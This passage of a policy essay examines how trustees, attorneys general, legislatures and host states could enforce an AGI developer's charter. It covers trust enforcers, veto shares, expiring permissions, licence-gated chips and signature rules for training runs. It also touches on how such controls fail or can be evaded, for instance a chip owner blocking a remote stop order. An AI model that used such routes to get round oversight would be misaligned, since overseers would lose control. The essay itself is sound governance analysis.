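The threat of punishment weakens gradually as violations become harder to detect, courts fall behind and the project has more to gain from breaking its charter, while the threat of withholding a resource keeps nearly all its force until the project finds a substitute, then loses it suddenly. Guardians may not notice in time, because a company that buys extra chips or builds its own power plant looks like any growing business.

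A guardian's leverage from withholding a resource depends on how long the project can continue without it, compared with how long the project needs to finish. Cutting off electricity gives strong leverage, since a data centre's backup generators usually have fuel for a few days. Withholding new chips gives little, because the ones already installed keep working. Withholding investors' money falls somewhere between, depending on how much cash the project has and how soon its bills come due.

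Staff are the most interesting case, partly because of Cotra's estimate of how much research labour has increased. Cotra starts from the fact that the pace of progress has doubled. A model's overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. The methods must therefore be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times as fast allowing for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

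Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. In this comparison, AI makes each researcher more productive without making any of them unnecessary. If half of them went on strike, the same formula implies that the search for better methods would slow by about 29%. That is the same proportion as before AI helped, but the search would be much faster to begin with, so Anthropic would lose more progress in each week of a strike than it would have two years ago.

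The staff's leverage will disappear once AI can do the work unsupervised. Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of whether a model could substitute for its researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. METR's interviewees described "signs of life" in AI's ability to contribute to training on its own. So researchers who care about their company's charter probably have about as much power to enforce it now as they ever will.

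### Is this too pessimistic?

A capability gap might open slowly or not at all. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical that AI will suddenly take off by improving itself, and Google's report gives this view some support. A slow gap would give courts time to work and regulators time to hire, but no single month would look like the time to object. If competitors then catch up, the threat of punishment recovers some of its force, because a company that expects to have equals again next year also expects to be around to pay its fines. But a company that expects to lose its lead soon also has a reason to use it quickly.

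Rivals may also remain close behind. This helps a guardian enforce promises about power, because a company with strong competitors gains less by abusing its lead. But rivals make promises about racing harder to enforce, because the best excuse for breaking a promise to slow down is the fear that a careless competitor will win, and that fear may be sincere.

A better objection is that a company still depends on the country it operates in. A lab could be two years ahead in AI research and still need the local grid, the police and a legal system that enforces its contracts. The American government could cut off a data centre in an afternoon, and having a clever model would not give the company an army. A capability gap is therefore not yet a decisive strategic advantage, and until it becomes one, the host state has enough leverage to enforce almost any charter.

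The host state may not want to intervene, though. The federal government has no duty to enforce OpenAI's Charter or Anthropic's mission, and a president who wants to stay ahead of China might prefer that the company broke them. The guardians who do have that duty can't cut the power, so they have to persuade the people who can, which again requires evidence. Mowshowitz would start by having Congress subpoena the full METR report and whatever else Anthropic knows. That would take the government almost no effort and would be a fair test of whether it wants the evidence.

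Finally, insiders may take the guardian's side. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). At Anthropic, Kaplan wrote that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and offered to work with other labs on shared limits. Refusal by people like these would hurt a project most, and they presumably want the rules they are asking for.

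But someone who wants every lab to slow down may not want their own lab to slow down alone. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run shortly before Pachocki's appeal, and in 2023 most of its staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Insiders would probably support a guardian more readily if it could also restrain their competitors, which the parties to a treaty could do and Anthropic's trustees can't.

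These objections make a fairly good case for leverage based on consent, for as long as the project needs its staff and its host. They don't make a good case for leverage based on punishment. If progress is twice as fast, a guardian that can only sue will usually act too late, and slower progress mostly delays the problem.

### What if the state is the project?

If a government builds AGI itself, the best objection to pessimism becomes a reason for it, because the project's owner now controls the police and the grid. Attorneys general, trustees and shareholders no longer serve as guardians. Fines are pointless, since the government would be paying itself. Breaking the charter could also make the government impossible to remove, which is a different kind of gain from the wealth a company might get.

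An AGI project would still need some outside consent, and constitutions have relied on that kind of need before. After 1689 the English Parliament authorised army discipline for only about a year at a time, so the crown had to keep asking for renewal. The American Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at once. A legislature could also fund an AGI project for short periods, and it could refuse to renew the money without having to prove that the project had breached its charter.

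Two American precedents show how a government can get around the legislature's control of spending. During the Second World War, Congress paid for the atomic bomb while only a handful of its members knew what the money was for. Legislators can't use the power of the purse to enforce a charter if they don't know the project exists. In 1984, Congress barred the government from funding the Contras in Nicaragua. White House staff raised money from Saudi Arabia and from secret arms sales to Iran instead, and the public did not learn of it for about two years. A government with the world's best AI could raise far more by selling the AI's services.

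AI could replace the officials and engineers who might refuse to work or who would carry out a court's order, and stockpiles weaken the threat of an embargo. That leaves the legislature's funding as the form of consent most likely to need renewal on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has noticed a breach. The legislature would have to vote much more often than it does for armies, because at 1.9 times the old pace, a two-year budget would fund what used to be nearly four years of progress before the next vote.

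## How could a charter equip its guardian in advance?

Attorneys general, trustees and judges mostly work with powers designed for hospitals, family fortunes or ordinary companies. A project writing its charter today can specify who may sue, what happens if nobody answers and how quickly a dispute must end. Its founders should do this early, while they still need investors, staff and governments to trust them.

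### A trust that must have an enforcer

English courts traditionally refused to uphold a trust for a non-charitable purpose, because nobody could take the trustees to court. *Non-charitable purpose trusts in the Channel Islands* recounts a case in which the judge held invalid a trust whose purposes included "the preservation of the independence and integrity of newspapers".

The Cayman Islands dealt with this in the 1990s by creating the Special Trusts Alternative Regime (STAR). A STAR trust must have an enforcer, and if it has no beneficiaries, at least one enforcer must have a duty to act, not just a right to. According to Carey Olsen's *A guide to Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2025), enforcers can inspect the trust's documents, sue the trustees and recover their costs from the trust fund. If the post stays empty for 30 days, the trustee can ask a court to fill it. A similar deadline would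 have helped at Anthropic, whose trust left a board seat empty for about five months.

*AA v JTC (Cayman) Limited* (2024), a case in the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands, shows how such an enforcer could control a company. The trust held shares, and its trustee had to exercise the shareholder rights as the enforcer instructed. On 29 January 2024 the enforcer asked the court to approve a "momentous" instruction, and the judge approved it two weeks later. He first checked that the enforcer had the power to give the instruction, sincerely believed that it served the trust's purpose, had decided reasonably and had no disqualifying conflict of interest. An AGI charter could copy both the enforcer's power to instruct the trustee and the court's review of momentous instructions.

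The weak point is the choice of enforcer. Cayman law lets the trust's founder take the job, and Mondaq's *When must a trustee apply to remove a protector* describes founders who appoint themselves or a trusted friend. The law also lets only an enforcer sue, so if the sole enforcer keeps quiet, nobody else can act. Carey Olsen's *Muted Voices* (2024) reports that the judge in a dispute over a family business called the voice of a STAR beneficiary "far more muted" than usual. *A Proposal for Flexibility in Private and Public Express Trust Enforcement* (Gillen, 2016) recommends letting founders name several possible enforcers and letting courts admit others. That seems clearly better than a single enforcer for a mission that belongs to everyone.

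### A share that carries only a veto

*Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas 2022) describes an American version of "steward ownership", which keeps control with the people who run a company but aims to stop them from abandoning its mission. Managers hold the votes, investors receive the profits, and an independent foundation holds one golden share. The foundation can veto a sale of the company or a change to its stated public benefit, but it can't give orders. Only two American companies used the model when Thomas wrote, a clothing manufacturer and a seller of art. The German search engine Ecosia has a similar structure. Its veto share carries 1% of the control rights, according to the Purpose Foundation.

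A company can abandon its stated mission without changing the wording. In Thomas's example, a manufacturer that promised to protect the environment switches to a cheaper, dirtier process, and the foundation has nothing to veto. An AI lab could do the same by moving its safety researchers to product work. Thomas suggests temporarily giving investors the right to vote for directors if the company misses agreed targets. An AGI charter could give that right to its guardian instead, for example whenever the company starts a large training run without its safety committee's signature.

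The news agency Reuters has tested a veto share for much longer. When it went public in 1984, its owners gave a company run by trustees a Founders Share, which let the trustees limit any shareholder to 15%. Rupert Murdoch's stake passed that limit, and the trustees told him to sell the excess or they would sell it for him. He sold, according to their later chairman, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, in The Baron's *Principles and power*. But in 2008 the trustees let the Thomson family's company take over Reuters despite the limit. Reuters was short of money, and the trustees relied on another of their principles, that it should keep its leading position in the news business. Ellemann-Jensen recalled "a damned good question" from a young journalist in Beijing, who asked how staff could be sure the trustees wouldn't break their ownership principle again.

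OpenAI's Charter has the same weakness, because it also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI. A guardian could cite that clause to approve almost any race. A charter should therefore state which principle takes priority when two conflict.

### Who pays for the lawyers?

The Reuters trustees have an unusually good funding arrangement. Under the *Deed of Mutual Covenant* (2021), Thomson Reuters must pay on demand whatever the trustees' company certifies it needs, including the cost of suing to enforce the principles. It can't withhold payment by claiming that the trustees owe it something. California's right to charge OpenAI's nonprofit for experts is much narrower. Thomson Reuters must also warn the trustees of anything that might cause a breach, and each trustee can enforce the deed alone.

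A company in a bitter dispute might still refuse to pay, and the guardian would then need money to sue for payment. The deed lets the trustees keep a balance of only about £50,000, which litigation in a London court would soon use up. Recovering costs from the trust fund, as STAR enforcers do, would not help if the fund consisted of one share that pays nothing, like Anthropic's Class T.

Endowing the guardian at the start would be safer. A billion dollars invested at 4% yields $40 million a year, enough for lawyers, some engineers and a modest amount of computing power. That is less than a tenth of one percent of Anthropic's value at its listing. The guardian should hold the money outside the AI industry, so that a breach doesn't make it richer, and hire lawyers who don't also work for the project.

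### Letting silence stop the project

A guardian who is overworked, frightened or bribed usually does nothing, and the project carries on. A charter can change this default by granting permissions that expire unless the guardian renews them. For instance, the board's authority to approve large training runs could last only 30 days at a time, and the companies that supply computing power could agree in their contracts to stop supplying it if that authority lapsed.

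Chips could eventually enforce such a rule themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip slows or shuts down until its operator obtains a new licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and so could block an order to stop, but could not forge a valid licence. A licence measured in computation also runs out sooner if the project trains faster, though better algorithms would let the project do more with each licence.

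These chips don't exist yet. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip meters, then four more years to deploy them widely. Even if they started now, wide deployment would come in 2032 at the earliest. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but Ansari considers those counters weak against a determined owner because firmware can access them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds the risk that someone could forge licences.

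The best legal precedent is the procedure that restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. Sanctions relief needed a fresh vote to continue, and it won only four of the nine votes required (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Iran responded by announcing that it would suspend a new arrangement with the nuclear inspectors (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*), so the guardians lost information by using the remedy. A year later, the committee that oversees the sanctions had no chair and no panel of experts (The National, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

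A charter can bring a rule back into force if the guardian doesn't renew the project's permission by a deadline, but someone still has to enforce the rule. An AGI charter should therefore tie the deadline to something that ends automatically, such as an electricity contract. It should also exempt security work and services that customers already depend on. Otherwise, the guardian will renew every permission for fear of causing an accident.

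### What if the project withholds the evidence?

A guardian normally has to prove a breach with records that the project controls. American trade law addresses a similar problem. When the Commerce Department investigates a foreign company for selling its goods too cheaply, and the company does not cooperate as well as it can, the department may draw adverse conclusions from whatever facts it has. This often leads to a much higher duty, which gives the company a strong reason to answer.

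A charter could provide that a judge or arbitrator will presume that requested records show a breach if the project fails to hand them over within ten days. Training would pause until the project proved otherwise. The project could protect genuine trade secrets by showing the records to inspectors with security clearances.

Insiders must not be able to cancel this rule. In Delaware, directors who set their own pay may have to prove that it is entirely fair. Thomas points out that they don't have to prove this if informed, disinterested shareholders approve the pay. In a golden-share company, managers and staff hold all the votes, so the directors could approve one another's pay.

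Shifting the burden of proof can also punish the innocent. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN required Iraq to account for its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq destroyed most of them that year but kept poor records, so it could not prove they were gone. The United States treated the gaps as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003, but found no stockpiles. An AI project might similarly be unable to prove that no secret copy of a model exists. The presumption should therefore cover only records that the charter required the project to keep, and it should lead first to a remedy that a judge can reverse.

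### A decision in 28 days

British builders used to go bankrupt while waiting for courts to decide who owed them money. A 1996 law gave either side of most construction contracts the right to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The loser must comply at once but can argue the whole case later in court or before an arbitrator. This procedure suits an AGI project well, because an unnecessary pause delays the project by a few weeks, while a forbidden training run may be impossible to undo.

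The project and its guardian could also agree on remedies beforehand. The project might have to pause if it hands over records late. An unlicensed run might let the guardian elect two directors, and a second might require the board to dismiss the chief executive. Votes and pauses are safer than a very large fine, because English and American courts may refuse to enforce an agreed payment far out of proportion to the harm.

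The speed of *AA v JTC* is a little misleading because nobody seems to have opposed the enforcer. By contrast, the fight over the family business produced five judgments between November 2023 and June 2025, according to Collas Crill's *STAR enforcer* (2025). One side's legal bill for a two-day hearing about costs was more than $1 million. A fixed deadline for decisions prevents such long disputes, but it also lets a guardian prepare a case for months and give the project only days to reply. Adjudicators will also sometimes get a technical question wrong. Builders accept the same risk, and courts make adjudication work by quickly enforcing even doubtful decisions. A charter would need courts willing to do the same in disputes about AI.

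### One training run, three guardians

Suppose a charter requires permission for any training run above 10^27 operations, and the permission must be renewed every 30 days. Three guardians can enforce this clause. A trustee can replace directors, California's attorney general can seek an injunction, and Japan, which hosts half of the project's chips, can cut their power.

This example uses invented numbers. A guardian that works properly objects to 70% of dangerous runs and mistakenly objects to 10% of safe ones. Suppose the trustee has become the chief executive's friend and approves every run. The attorney general is slow and misses half of the deadlines, and Japan has the records it needs to decide only half of the cases. When either of these two does decide, it judges as accurately as a guardian that works properly. The table compares four rules, assuming that the guardians judge independently.

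| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped: guardians in good order | Safe runs stopped: guardians in good order | Dangerous runs stopped: guardians impaired | Safe runs stopped: guardians impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if any one objects | 97% | 27% | 58% | 10% |
| Stop if two object | 78% | 3% | 12% | Under 1% |
| Stop unless two sign | 78% | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Stop unless all three sign | 97% | 27% | 98% | 80% |

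The two middle rules work equally well when everyone does their job. But when the guardians are impaired, requiring two objections stops only 12% of dangerous runs, while requiring two signatures stops 72%. In a typical case, the trustee signs at once, the attorney general is still reading, and Japan won't sign without the records. By day 30 the run has only one of the two signatures it needs, so it stops. The project can restart the run by giving Japan the records and convincing Japan that it is safe.

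The rule also stops 30% of safe runs. That is acceptable if a pause delays progress by a few weeks and a dangerous run could do far more harm. Requiring all three signatures looks worse, because it would stop 80% of safe runs and the project would soon press to repeal the clause.

Overlap helps much less if the guardians depend on the same source of information. If all three read one company report and it leaves out the danger, none of them will object. The trustee should therefore hear from the board and staff, the attorney general should use subpoenas, and Japan should watch the chips and electricity. Their interests should differ too, because a favour that wins over a trustee may mean nothing to a government. The company could still offer all of them early access to its best model, so the charter should forbid them to accept it.

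Several guardians may also wait for one another. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose that objecting costs a guardian 1 in political trouble, and that stopping a dangerous run is worth 4 to each guardian, whoever objects. A lone guardian would object and come out 3 ahead. With *n* guardians, each gains by waiting if another is likely enough to act. If they all behave alike, they settle at the point where acting and waiting pay equally:

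4 × *q*^(*n*−1) = 1

Here *q* is the chance that any one guardian stays silent. With two guardians, *q* is 1/4, and the chance that neither objects is 1/16, about 6%. With three, *q* rises to 1/2, and the chance that nobody objects doubles to 1/8, about 13%. If runs require the guardians' signatures, a dangerous run can't go ahead just because everyone stayed silent, though guardians may then wait for each other to approve the safe ones. Giving each guardian a deadline and publishing who missed it would help with both problems.

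### Who guards the guardian?

A guardian who can stop a project by withholding a signature can also demand something in return for signing. Japan might insist on receiving the model first, or an attorney general might want a data centre in a district with an upcoming election. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that whoever sets the rules for chips with these guarantees built in could gain great power over their use at very little expense. A guardian with enough of that power would in effect own the project.

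A charter can reduce the danger by letting guardians refuse a run but never order one, and by never giving them the model's weights. They should have to give reasons based on the charter, as the Cayman enforcer did. The two-signature rule also stops any single guardian from holding up the project to extract concessions.

Appointing the guardian's members is harder. A committee that includes members chosen by press associations nominates the Reuters trustees, who must leave after 15 years. At the Purpose Foundation, which holds veto shares in many companies, a council elected by those companies must approve the foundation's board elections and any change to its articles. This restrains the foundation, and it is tolerable because no single company should dominate the council. If a guardian watched only one lab, the same rule would let that lab choose its own guardian.

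There are good reasons to make it possible to correct a guardian. Pennsylvania's attorney general probably cost Hershey's school a lot of money by blocking a sale. A limit of 10^27 operations will become outdated as labs learn to do more with less computation. Thomas cites research finding that when founders lock in their control of a company, the costs tend to grow over time and the benefits to shrink. The same could happen with a guardian whose powers are permanent. A guardian might even stop a careful lab and so let a careless one take the lead.

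But a project will most want to remove its guardian when the guardian is refusing something valuable, and its managers may sincerely believe that the guardian is wrong. OpenAI's board lost its fight in five days. Even a guardian with strong formal protection may bargain its powers away. Nobody can change the Reuters deed without the consent of the trustees' company and each press association. Yet in 2018, when Thomson Reuters sold a majority of its financial business to investors led by Blackstone, the parties agreed to narrow two of the five principles to cover only Reuters instead of the whole group.

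The two concerns conflict less if the charter makes it easy to appeal a guardian's decision but hard to dismiss the guardian. The project could take any refusal to an independent panel, which would have 28 days to decide while the run stayed paused. Guardians would serve a single fixed term, and only a court could remove them early, for misconduct or incapacity. Any change to their powers would take effect a year later and leave existing refusals in place. A guardian who kept losing appeals would have to explain why to the court. The project would then have a strong incentive to influence who sits on the panel, so the panel's members should be in office before the first dispute.
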